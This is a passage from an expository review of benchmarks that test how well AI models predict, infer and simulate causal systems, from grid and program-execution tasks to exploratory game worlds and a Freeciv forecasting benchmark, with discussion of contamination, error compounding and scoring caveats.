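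The model's extra training hadn't included the unseen half of the questions in any form, so it wasn't looking up their answers. Learning from similar problems isn't cheating either, since people learn arithmetic that way. But the finding suggests that success on random MuSR questions may show only how well a model handles similar questions, not how well it reasons in general. In the same way, success on sums without an incoming carry doesn't show whether a model can do sums with one.

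### Freshly generated questions

One remedy is to test a model on questions that didn't exist when its training ended. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring an inflation gap:

inflation gap = score on public questions − score on matched unreleased questions

In a 2024 comparison of 20 models, researchers wrote new questions to match a public question-answering benchmark and used four statistical checks to make sure the two sets were alike. Some models still scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions.

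The matching matters because harder new questions can also produce a gap. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 75.8% to 62.5% on the changed versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models may have relied on familiarity with the original tasks, but the changes may also have made some tasks harder.

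New questions also have to differ from existing ones in substance, not just in wording. None of the 400 questions generated for *CoEval* shared a run of 13 words with any of 491 items from five public benchmarks. This is good evidence that the questions weren't copied, but they could still be reworded versions of existing items. Spiesberger and colleagues tried a 13-word filter on their reworded duplicates, and it removed only 6% of those for CodeForces and 0.1% of those for MBPP.

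Prediction tests have an advantage here because a program can generate new circuits and calculate the answers. The full adder is a poor choice for a test, since its truth table appears in many textbooks. An examiner could instead keep its three inputs and five gates, but choose AND, OR or XOR for each gate and connect it to any two earlier variables. This gives almost 14 million circuits, although many behave identically. The examiner could publish some of these and keep others secret. Because both sets come from the same generator, their difficulty should differ only by chance. With 200 independent questions in each set, chance would produce a score gap of more than ten percentage points less than 5% of the time.

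A developer could still train a model on thousands of circuits from the same generator. The MuSR results suggest that this might raise the model's score on the secret circuits without improving its reasoning about other causal systems. To check, the examiner could keep a different kind of question secret, such as the same logic described as valves and pipes, and see whether the model does as well on it.

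## How well do AI systems predict when they are told the rules?

The most direct prediction test gives the system the rules, the full starting state and everything that happens afterwards. Only one answer is possible, and the system can find it by applying the rules. The earlier timing question about the adder was a test of this kind. Missing information can't explain a wrong answer, although a slip or a badly formatted reply can.

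### Predicting how a grid changes

Each question in Xu and colleagues' *Grid-Bench* gives a starting grid, the rules and a list of events, and asks for the whole final grid. The grids have two, three or four dimensions and about 250 cells, each containing a number. In a four-dimensional grid, each cell has four coordinates. The events in each list come from the same family, out of eight, except for instructions to set a single cell to a given value.

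Six models answered the same 1,488 questions. They could reason at length first but couldn't run code or use other tools. The main results come from 192 histories, with separate questions about the grid after 0, 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64 events. With no events, the models only had to copy the starting grid, and all six did so almost perfectly. This table gives the percentage of grids they got completely right after that:

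| Model | 1 event | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 76 | 45 | 30 | 13 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 71 | 47 | 32 | 18 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 17 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 78 | 16 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Claude 5 Sonnet's last score needs a caveat because, after 64 events, the model returned no valid grid for 134 of the 192 questions. The 58 grids it returned had 90% of their cells right on average. The researchers capped reasoning and answer together at 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which may partly explain the failures.

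Accuracy also varied greatly between families. Each number below is out of 96 questions, from 24 histories at four lengths (8 to 64 events):

| Family | What one event does | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude 5 Sonnet | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELABEL | Gives a connected patch of equal cells a new value | 79 | 57 | 26 |
| COMPRESS | Slides all values to one side and merges equal neighbours, as in the game 2048 | 63 | 29 | 11 |
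| MOVE | Moves all cells with one value in a straight line, up to a limit or an obstacle | 41 | 31 | 10 |
| PAINT | Replaces one value with another near a chosen cell | 37 | 27 | 5 |
| REFLECT | Mirrors the contents of a box | 29 | 14 | 4 |
| STENCIL | Adds neighbours' values to each cell near a chosen cell | 24 | 17 | 3 |
| MIX | Does a similar sum for cells connected to a chosen cell | 24 | 15 | 2 |
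| LAYER | Grows or shrinks a connected patch by one layer | 17 | 11 | 2 |

RELABEL was the easiest family for every model, but its histories seldom made two patches merge, so this result may be due as much to the sampling as to the rule. Extra dimensions made long histories harder. After one event, GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in two, three and four dimensions, but after 16 events it got 49 of 64 grids right in two dimensions, 21 in three and 17 in four.

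### What the wrong grids look like

After eight events, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had similar exact-match scores, with 33 and 31 of 192 grids right. But on the 84 questions where both returned a valid but wrong grid, Kimi had a median of 14 wrong cells and MiniMax had a median of 67, about a quarter of the grid. Kimi was applying many of the rules correctly even when its final grid was wrong.

The same thing happens within a single model. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted none of the MOVE or LAYER grids correctly after 64 events, but its median error was 9.5 cells for MOVE and 103 for LAYER. A likely reason for the larger LAYER error is that LAYER events act on whole patches, so one wrong cell can change which cells a later event fills or clears.

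With 16 or more events, every model did better on cells whose final value matched their starting value than on cells that should have changed. After 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol got 89% of the unchanged cells right and 74% of the changed ones, while MiniMax M2.5 got 73% and 30%. Accuracy on the changed cells is better evidence that a model applied the rules, because copying the starting grid gets none of them right. Over all cells, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81.6% and MiniMax 52.4%, while copying would have scored about 51% on the same questions.

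### How small errors compound

If a system gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. Suppose a system adds two 64-bit numbers by working through a chain of 64 adders. If it gets each adder right 99% of the time, it will get 53% of the sums right. If it gets each adder right 99.9% of the time, it will get 94% of the sums right.

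The number of steps after which the chance of success falls to one half is

ln(1/2) / ln(p)

which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the system last ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude that small gains on short tasks can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

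GPT-5.6 Sol got 183 of the 192 one-event grids right, so we can estimate p as 0.953 and compare the formula with its actual results:

| Events | Grids right | Predicted by pⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76% | 68% |
| 16 | 45% | 46% |
| 32 | 30% | 22% |
| 64 | 13% | 5% |

The formula gets the general shape right, but at the end accuracy falls more slowly than the formula predicts. Changing p doesn't fix this. For example, p = 0.97 gives about the right accuracy after 64 events (14%), but far too high an accuracy after 16 (61%).

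The main reason is probably that some histories are much easier than others. Suppose p is 0.99 for half the histories and 0.9 for the other half. After 64 events, the system will get about 26% of them right, nearly all from the easy half. If p were 0.945, the average, for every history, it would get only 3% right. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 25 successes after 64 events, 24 were in RELABEL and COMPRESS. The longer histories also contain instructions to set a single cell, which are never the first event and are presumably easier than the family's own events.

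Within one family, accuracy can fall faster than the formula predicts. GPT-5.6 Sol got 22 of 24 PAINT grids right after eight events. Since 64 events are eight sets of eight, the formula predicts that it would get (22/24)⁸, or about half, right after 64 events, but it got none right. The sample is small, but so large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Later steps may be harder because the current grid looks less and less like the one in the question.

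The formula does not fit Claude 5 Sonnet's results. The model's 71% accuracy after one event implies 7% after eight, but it scored 47%. On 51 of the 192 histories, it got a shorter version wrong and a longer one right. It may have reasoned less carefully about questions that looked easy, in which case its one-event score is a poor estimate of its accuracy per step.

### Do errors cause more errors?

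*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to a smaller task called Alien Grid. Five older models with no special training in reasoning had to track a 3 × 3 grid through 5 to 50 rotations, shifts and corner swaps, writing out the grid after each step. The best three had a p of about 0.93, so their chance of success fell to half after about ten steps.

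Chapra and colleagues call the formula optimistic because one error makes further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues also found that models make more mistakes when they can see their earlier mistakes, although reasoning before answering reduces the effect. Errors after the first don't affect the chance of a perfect run, so they don't make the formula optimistic if p is the chance of getting a step right when every earlier step was right. If someone instead estimates p by averaging over all steps, including those after the first mistake, the estimate will be too low and the formula will be too pessimistic.

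A final answer can also be right after a wrong step. In a chain of adders, if a wrong carry enters a column where A and B are equal, that column's digit will be wrong. But the carry out depends only on A and B, so the error doesn't reach later columns, and the system could still predict the last carry correctly. Across the three tasks in Chapra and colleagues' benchmark, 14.5% of correct final answers followed at least one wrong intermediate step. On Alien Grid, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 10% of the time after 50 steps, while the accuracy predicted from its fitted p was less than 3%.

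Some steps are also more likely to go wrong than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a language model's errors are concentrated at a few decision points, so reliability depends on the number of those points rather than the length of the output. They add that the errors tend to differ between attempts, which is why a majority vote helps.

Voting can almost stop errors from compounding. If a system gets each adder column right 99% of the time and takes the majority of three independent attempts at every column, its error rate per column falls from 1% to about 0.03%. It then gets 98% of 64-column sums right instead of 53%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used voting to complete a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

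Voting over several attempts corrects occasional slips but not errors caused by a wrong rule. A system with the faulty carry model, which ignores H, would get the same columns wrong in all three attempts, so the vote would also be wrong. An examiner who sees a low score on long histories can therefore repeat a few of the questions to help tell which kind of error caused it.

### Predicting what a program does

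A computer program is also a system with known dynamics, since its code determines how its variables change. CRUXEval (Gu et al., 2024) contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Models must predict a function's output for a given input, or find an input that would produce a given output.

The best models get close to a perfect score on a test of predicting what a program will output. *CWM* (2025) reports that Meta's Code World Model, which was trained partly on records of programs running, predicted 94% of outputs correctly when it reasoned in words. It scored 88% when it wrote out the program's state line by line, but used fewer than half as many tokens. In a later test, *Debugging code world models* (2026) found that text strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the model's wrong answers, so its mistakes were strongly related to the type of data.

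A near-perfect score on CRUXEval can also be misleading. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) took 684 of the functions and made ten new inputs for each:

| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Functions with every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97% | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 80% | 56% |

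GPT-5.2 also fell to 76% when the researchers kept the original inputs and only renamed the variables. When they instead added instructions about data types and error messages, it scored 76% on the original inputs, the same as on the new ones. Its 99% score seems to have depended on the exact wording of the published questions, which suggests memorisation. The researchers used each model's default settings, so GPT-5.2 might have done better with more reasoning.

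Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, wrote a harder test with 400 cases from 371 programs, many of them solutions to programming contests. Each case has four questions. Two ask for the program's final output, once for an input that gives a short run and once for an input that gives a longer one. The other two use the longer run and ask for the values of several variables, either partway through a loop or just after it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest scores:

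| Question | With reasoning | With minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables partway through a loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

Models were less accurate on longer runs overall. In 2,397 comparisons using the same Python program, models went from right to wrong on the longer run 528 times and from wrong to right 147 times. Chen and colleagues caution that the longer inputs also changed the values involved and the path through the code, so length alone may not explain the difference.

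A model can sometimes predict a program's result without working through every step. In one of the cases, a loop runs five times for the short input and 1,002 times for the long one. A model that got each repetition right 99% of the time would get all 1,002 right about once in 24,000 attempts. But the long input is "01" repeated 501 times, and the amounts the loop adds to its total follow a pattern: 0, 2, 2, 2, 4, 2, 6, 2 and so on. Every second amount is 2, and the others go up in twos. Anyone who notices this can calculate the total, 251,502, in a few lines. Using this shortcut is arguably better evidence of understanding than working through 1,002 repetitions carefully, but a correct answer doesn't show which method the model used.

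Some programs were too hard for every model. On 120 questions about one routine from a widely used Python library for networks, the best of the seven model settings got six right and the others got none.

### From the output back to the input

Program prediction becomes abduction when a model is given an output and asked for an input that would produce it. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) tested ten model versions on predicting both outputs and inputs for 500 problems. Average accuracy was 54% for outputs and 47% for inputs. It was 72% and 66% on the simpler half of the problems, and 36% and 28% on the more complex half, which all came from real software projects.

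Several inputs can give the same output, so the researchers checked each answer by running the program on it instead of comparing it with a stored answer. One program had printed 80 when given 80 and 970. Four models suggested 54 and 3, which also make it print 80, so the researchers marked them correct. The backward questions were lenient because a model had to find only one possible cause. A model that passes them might still be unable to list all the causes or say how likely each one is.

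### What is left out when the rules are given

These tests measure how reliably a system can carry out rules without running code. *Codoku* (2026) describes a pilot study in which an AI agent that could run code solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each in under five minutes. A model allowed to run code could probably do well on *Grid-Bench* too, by turning the stated rules into a program.

Such a program would score 100%, as the simulator that produced the correct grids does by definition, but it could not have worked out the rules from examples or noticed that a rule was wrong. A model's perfect score likewise doesn't show whether it could find the rules itself or decide which variables matter, because the examiner has already chosen the variables.

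*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), by contrast, trained small neural networks on 10 million human chess games without telling them the rules. The networks had to predict the full state of the game after every move, including whether castling was still allowed. The largest networks, with roughly 40 million parameters, got at least 99.95% of the states exactly right in new human games, but only 96.6% to 99.0% in games of the same length made of random legal moves. The rules were the same, so the networks must have relied partly on what people usually play. Random games that ran to their natural end, which are often much longer, were harder still. One network scored 98.7% on the shorter random games, second of four, but 61% on the full-length ones, the lowest of the four.

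## How well do AI systems predict when rules or hidden states must be inferred?

The chess networks worked out the rules from millions of games that people had played. An examiner can also let an AI system experiment on an unfamiliar causal system. For example, the examiner could hide the adder's gates, let the AI system set A, B and C, and show it only X and Y. Eight experiments would reveal the whole truth table if the AI system waited for the outputs to settle after each one. In the earlier example with delays, an AI system that looked after one step would have seen X at 1 and Y at 0, the reverse of the final values. A wrong prediction might therefore come from careless experiments as well as from poor reasoning about the results.

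### Exploring 43 small worlds

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutumnBench, a set of 43 small worlds built for tests of this kind. Each world is a grid, usually 16 cells by 16, whose coloured objects follow rules that the player has to discover. Some worlds resemble Atari games or the strategy game Nim, while others imitate growing plants or sandcastles. Seventeen of them involve chance. The player sees only the colours, but hidden variables such as a timer may also affect what happens.

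The test follows a general procedure that the researchers call WorldTest. The player first explores for as long as it likes, with no goal and no score. It can press four arrow keys, click on a cell, wait for a step or reset the world to its starting state. It knows what type of task will follow, but not the details. When it chooses to move on, it gets one of three tasks:

- Masked frames: the player watches a recorded sequence with part of the later frames hidden, then picks the missing part of the final frame from six options.
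- Change detection: the player acts in a version of the world in which one rule changes at some point, and has to identify the step at which this happened. Late answers earn partial credit, and answers more than one step early earn nothing.
- Planning: the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without using the reset.

Each world comes with all three tasks, which makes 129 problems. The researchers tested five models from 2025 and later added Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, to check whether the test was still hard. These are their scores in per cent:

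| Model | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 | 39.9 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 | 15.7 |

Guessing among six options gives 16.7% on the masked frames, so Qwen3-235B was barely better than chance there. On planning, a program that pressed random keys for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 40% of the time, more often than any of the 2025 models. This comparison slightly favors the random program, because a model could give up much sooner. But the random program always succeeded in nine of the worlds, so a model's success in those worlds is poor evidence that it had learned the rules.

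### Comparing people with models

Warrier and colleagues also recruited 517 people online and report a human score of 90.2%, more than twice that of Opus 4.6. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score for that problem is the 80th percentile of their results, not the average. The researchers chose this measure because the results varied widely, often due to differences in participants' effort.

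Using the 80th percentile for the human score makes a big difference. On a problem marked right or wrong, five successes in 20 attempts are enough for a human score of 100%. If each person had an even chance of solving such a problem, the human score would be 100% about 99 times out of 100. A model with the same chance would average 50%, because each model attempted each problem only once. People may well be better than these models at learning how the worlds work, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures. Comparing averages would be fairer, as would giving each model 20 attempts and taking the 80th percentile.

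The models' scores are also uncertain because they come from single attempts and depend on how the instructions are worded. On 24 of the problems, Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 6% and 26% depending on which of four prompts it received. The researchers recommend that future tests report results for several prompts.

### How people and models explore

People and models explored differently, and this finding depends less on how the researchers scored the tasks. Warrier and colleagues counted the distinct actions each player tried. Resetting and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's actions, but together they made up less than 7% of every 2025 model's actions. People reset every world at least once, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds.

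After a reset, people often repeated nearly the same actions as before. Their actions just before and just after a reset had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Repeating a sequence with one change can show what the change does. The researchers suspect that people were testing hypotheses, but did not run an experiment to check.

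Waiting matters because many of these worlds change by themselves. In one of them, Claude 4 Sonnet found a single blue cell and pressed the arrow keys to see how it moved. It concluded that the left key moved the cell right and the other three keys moved it left. Its notes record one check for automatic movement, using a "step" command that had no visible effect, but no use of the wait action. In the recorded sequence that followed, the cell moved around without any key presses. If the cell was also moving by itself during the exploration, as it may have been, the model mistook chance movements for effects of its own actions.

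Players who explored more triggered more of each world's conditional rules, which apply only when some condition holds, such as a click on a particular object. People triggered 92.5% of these rules at least once, and the 2025 models triggered between 69% and 82.5%. Four of the five models scored significantly higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.40. Better exploration may not have caused the higher scores, since a simple world may be easier both to explore and to predict.

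Warrier and colleagues also report that models tended to keep using a rule they had inferred, even after detecting that frames in the test contradicted it. They base this on reading the models' notes and don't report how often it happened.

An agent can know how a world works and still score low because it uses that knowledge badly. A program written for the study had the exact code of every world, but it did significantly worse than the human benchmark on all three types of task. It searched at most ten steps ahead when planning, and it tried to detect changes by taking random actions and comparing the results with a simulation of the original rules.

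### Newer models in unfamiliar games

Later models have been catching up with people on a similar task. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately contrary to common sense. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help. Players play each game five or ten times and can use what they learned in earlier rounds. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between rounds while the underlying rules stay the same.

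The researchers put scores from different games on a common scale. The peak is a player's best round, and the average covers all rounds:

| Player | Peak | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Top human performance | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Top five human performances, averaged | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 |

The human figures again come from the best performers, here ranked by their peak scores. Even so, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra averaged higher than the top human performance. The best models probably no longer trail humans by the large margin found in AutumnBench, although nobody has confirmed this by testing them on the same 43 worlds.

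Part of the improvement may come from the software around the models. In the comparison above, the models worked inside OpenCode, a coding tool that let them keep files and run calculations. Claude Opus 5 peaked at 74.5 in OpenCode, but at 53.4 in a simpler setup that kept nothing from one round to the next.

How a model stores its experience also affects whether it can correct a mistake. Kimi K3 did better with complete records of earlier rounds than with any of four methods that condensed them into lessons or procedures. *Learn2Play Bench* describes a game about combining ingredients to make gems, in which a system running Opus 5 saw one combination fail and wrote itself a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. With the original record, it could have seen how little evidence supported the rule. Complete records were not best for every model, however. Among these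 methods, Opus 5 scored highest with one that rewrote its own instructions.

Game scores measure prediction only indirectly. In a game about running a haunted inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests, but it didn't plan ahead and left a later guest with nowhere safe to stay. An examiner who saw only the score might have concluded that the agent hadn't learned the rule.

### A strategy game with recorded secrets

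In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, models read reports about a simulated world and answer questions about it, without exploring it themselves. The worlds come from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, trade, do research and go to war. Li and colleagues ran 475 worlds, each with three to ten civilisations controlled by the game's own program, and chose four decision points in each. At each of these 1,900 points, a model gets three reports, usually 40 turns apart, with a summary of the events between them.

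The questions are of three kinds:

1. Forecasting what anyone could observe. How many cities will a civilisation have in 60 turns, and how much gold? Will it form an alliance?
2. Inferring what the reports leave out. Which civilisation is the most aggressive? How common are disasters in this world?
3. Predicting the effects of an edit. If a civilisation suddenly received a technology, what would change?

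The game records every hidden value, so Li and colleagues could check answers to the second kind of question against the true values. But several personality traits had little or no effect in the standard game, so the reports could have contained little evidence of them. The researchers made five changes to the game's code to strengthen these effects and let relations between civilisations vary more. In their version, an aggressive civilisation resists a ceasefire for longer, and one that likes building puts up more buildings and trains fewer soldiers. They also dropped questions about illness, which affects city size but never appears in the reports.

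For the third kind of question, they saved the game at a decision point and ran it forward four times. The first run was an unedited control, and the second repeated it to check that the game could be replayed. In the third run they made a real edit, and in the fourth a placebo edit, which looked similar but should have had little effect. For instance, the real edit might destroy a civilisation's large cities while the placebo destroyed its small ones, or raise a trait by 90 points while the placebo raised it by 3. In the adder, forcing H to 1 would be a real edit for Y when G is 0 and a placebo when G is 1.

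The edit's effect is the difference between the edited run and the control. It isn't a pure measure of cause and effect, because an edit can also change which random numbers the game uses later. The placebo runs show how large these accidental differences tend to be. In 56% of the comparisons, the placebo made no difference.

### Good forecasts and weak inferences

Li and colleagues tested eleven models. The table gives results for four of them in the main setting, where reports cover the whole world. The composite score also includes two other settings. In one, reports cover only what a single civilisation can see. The other uses different game rules, maps and difficulty levels.

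| | Composite | Quantities | Traits | World rules | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.5 | 0.33 | 54% | 48% | −0.08 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7 | 0.27 | 56% | 50% | −0.60 | 63% |
| Kimi K3 | 21.9 | 0.34 | 50% | 43% | −0.35 | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 19.2 | 0.37 | 50% | 44% | −0.25 | 57% |
| Expert reference | 51.2 | 0.37 | 56% | 70% | 0.13 | 76% |
| Simple baseline | – | 0 | 50% | 40% | 0 | 50% |

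The composite score runs from 0 to 100. Opus 5 scored highest of the eleven systems, at about 29. GPT-6 Astra, which was not among the eleven, scored 36.6, but the researchers tested it on only 60 decision points.

The expert reference is GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual on the game, tools for calculation and more room to work through the questions in order. It saw the same reports as the other models but scored 51, against 28 for Sol alone. Much of what held Sol back was therefore a lack of knowledge about the game or of tools for using that knowledge. Sol received the manual and tools together, so we can't say how much each contributed.

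When models predict quantities, a score of 0 means they did no better than extending the recent trend in a straight line, and the highest achievable score is estimated at 0.68. GLM-5.3 scored highest of the eleven models and matched the expert reference. But when asked which of two civilisations had more of a trait, it was right just under half the time, slightly below chance.

Scores near 50% on traits mostly reflect how hard the question was, because the reports contain little evidence about traits. Li and colleagues gave a statistical model 33 detailed measures of each civilisation's behaviour over 80 turns, including some that the language models couldn't see. The statistical model put only 59% of the pairs in the right order. Sol came close to that with 56%, and the manual and tools didn't raise its score.

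The questions about world rules are more revealing. The models had to say whether disasters, city growth and research were in the low, middle or high range. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 40% for always choosing the most common answer and 70% for the expert reference, which used the same reports. The manual gave the formulas for growth and research, so a model could work backwards from what had happened to the hidden setting. This kind of inference, called abduction, depends on knowing how the setting affects the outcome. A model that doesn't know the formula for how much food a city needs to grow can't tell from the city's growth whether that requirement is set high or low.

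The composite scores broadly agreed with the models' rankings at forecasting real events. The correlations with four forecasting leaderboards were between 0.79 and 0.95, but each is based on only four to six models. A general index of AI capability matched three of the four leaderboards even more closely, so the agreement is weak evidence that the test measures something specific to forecasting.

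### Predicting what an edit will do

To score a predicted effect, Li and colleagues compare a model's forecast for the edited world with its own forecast for the unedited one. The score for the size of the effects is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the actual effects)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. Suppose an edit changes two quantities by +10 and −4, and a model predicts +25 and −2. The model gets both directions right, but its absolute errors add up to 17 and the absolute effects to 14, so it scores 1 − 17/14, or about −0.21, which is worse than if it had predicted no effect.

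In the main setting, ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. The exception, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gave unreadable answers to at least a third of these questions, which were counted as wrong. But all eleven models scored below zero on size, and nine scored below −0.3. When a model got the direction right, it predicted more than twice the actual effect between 17% and 35% of the time. With reports from a single civilisation's point of view, Opus 5 scored barely above zero on size, at +0.01.

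Random differences between runs limit how well any predictor could score. For effect size, the estimated ceiling is 0.39 rather than 1. The 92% ceiling used for direction applies only to effects larger than the typical placebo difference. Over all scored effects, a perfect predictor would get an estimated 71%, which is much closer to Opus 5's 65%. The expert reference got 76%, partly because its many predictions of no effect didn't count towards this score.

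The composite also overstates the models' performance because its floor for size is −1. Opus 5's size score of −0.08 therefore counts as 66% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. A program that always predicted no effect, using no information about the game, would reach 72%.

The placebo edits suggest that the models weren't responding to the content of the edits. On average, Sol changed its forecasts by the same amount for real and placebo edits, and Opus 5's changes were nearly the same for both. The expert reference responded almost only to real edits. Li and colleagues conclude that models overreact to being told about an edit.

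Some of the apparent effects may instead have been chance differences between two answers. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and the models forecast the edited and unedited worlds in separate conversations. The expert reference worked through the questions in sequence, so it could keep its forecasts consistent. An examiner could test this explanation by asking a model for the unedited forecast twice. If those two forecasts differed as much as the edited and unedited ones, overreaction would not be the cause.

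Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made better forecasts when given notes drawn from three games outside the test. Its score for quantities rose from 0.27 to 0.35, and its score for the size of real effects rose from −0.51 to −0.28. But its score on placebos improved by just as much, so the notes seem to have improved its forecasts in general without helping it learn which edits matter.

### Right answers after wrong steps

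A model can forecast the strategy game correctly even if it got an earlier step wrong. To look for such cases, Li and colleagues had five models also predict quantities a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to the final date. In one version, the models filled in a table. In the other, they wrote a small simulation of the game, which the researchers ran 50 times.

Depending on the model, 4.7% to 9.5% of predictions beat the trend line at the final date but not at the earlier ones. Scoring only the final answers would have missed this. Some of these cases don't show bad reasoning, because a trend line is hardest to beat over short periods. Some of the final answers may also have been lucky. A wrong intermediate state is clearly an error in a deterministic system, such as the grids with stated rules, but here even an ideal forecaster would sometimes be wrong.

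Writing out the steps helped only Sol, the strongest of the five models, to predict effects. On 30 decision points, its score for predicting effect size rose from −0.53 when it answered freely to −0.30 with a table and −0.24 with a simulation, but even the best of these was worse than predicting no effect. The other four models did worse when they had to write a simulation. Kimi K3's score, for instance, fell from −0.36 to −0.54. A simulation depends on the rules the model writes into it, so a model that misunderstands how the game works may make worse predictions when it has to write those rules out.

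### Do better predictors give better advice?

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions helped a player of the game. The player was always Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which controlled one civilisation in each of 76 worlds from turn 60 to turn 210. Its average score was 157.5 without an adviser, 164.0 when another copy of the same model supplied forecasts and advice, and 160.8 when Kimi K3 did. The results varied so much between worlds that both gains could be due to chance.

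A shorter experiment compared four advisers at a single decision in each of 36 worlds. The player either reviewed its own plan or revised it with an adviser's help, and the researchers ran each plan four times for 20 turns. Compared with self-review, advice from Sol raised the score by 1.4 points on average and advice from Opus 5 by 1.3, while Flash-Next's made almost no difference and Kimi K3's lowered the score by 0.7. None of these differences was reliable, although Opus 5 did reliably better than Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at forecasting but the worst at inferring hidden traits and rules, and the researchers suggest that good advice depends more on the second ability. This is plausible, but four advisers are too few to establish it.

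In one case, Opus 5 gave useful advice despite forecasting the score poorly. The player was about to abandon two undefended cities because a calculator had put the probability of losing them at 1. Opus 5 pointed out that this was the probability of losing them *if somebody attacked*, and that an attack was far from certain. The player moved one defender and bought another. Twenty turns later it had 3.75 cities on average, compared with 1.75 under the original plan. The advice was good because Opus 5 understood what the probability meant, not because it could predict the game. Its middle estimate for the score under the original plan was 155, but the actual scores were between 83 and 111.

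In another case, Sol put the chance of losing any city at 7% but still recommended higher taxes and stronger defences. The player followed the advice and finished eight points lower than under its original plan. No city fell under either plan. The researchers picked both cases after seeing the results, so they can't be used to estimate how often advice helps.

### Where the two designs agree

AutumnBench and CIVWORLDBENCH differ most in who chooses the evidence. In AutumnBench, the player chooses it, so a model may fail because it never tried the right action. In CIVWORLDBENCH, which uses a strategy game, every model reads the same reports, so poor exploration can't explain a low score. But this also means that CIVWORLDBENCH doesn't test how well a model designs experiments.

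In both tests, performance depended heavily on the type of question, which a single total score would hide. Opus 4.6 solved 56% of AutumnBench's planning problems but scored 20% on detecting changes. In the other test, GLM-5.3 scored highest at forecasting quantities but did no better than chance on traits.

The two studies also suggest that models have trouble working out what new information implies. In AutumnBench, models kept a rule after seeing frames that contradicted it. In the strategy game, they changed their forecasts after edits that hardly mattered. The evidence for both findings has gaps. The AutumnBench finding rests on a reading of the models' notes, and the forecast changes may partly reflect random variation between answers.

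Researchers could separate exploration from inference by giving a model the full record of a person's exploration of an AutumnBench world, then setting it the usual tasks. A sharp rise in its score would mean that its own experiments had been the problem. Otherwise, the difficulty would lie in drawing conclusions from experiments or using those conclusions. Warrier and colleagues compared how people and models explore but did not swap their records, and they leave the question of cause to later work.

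## Can a system pass without the right causal model?

None of the models in those two benchmarks came close to a perfect score. But on some tests, a system could score perfectly with a wrong causal model, and the adder is a simple proof of this.

Suppose a system's model of the adder is the earlier mutant, which has an XOR gate in place of the OR gate at Y. Because G and H are never both 1 in the settled circuit, this model has the same truth table as the correct one for all eight variables. A system can answer any question about the undisturbed, settled circuit by finding the rows that match the information it is given and adding up their probabilities. Both models therefore give the same answers to every forward, backward and sideways question, whatever the input frequencies, so these questions cannot reveal the mistake.

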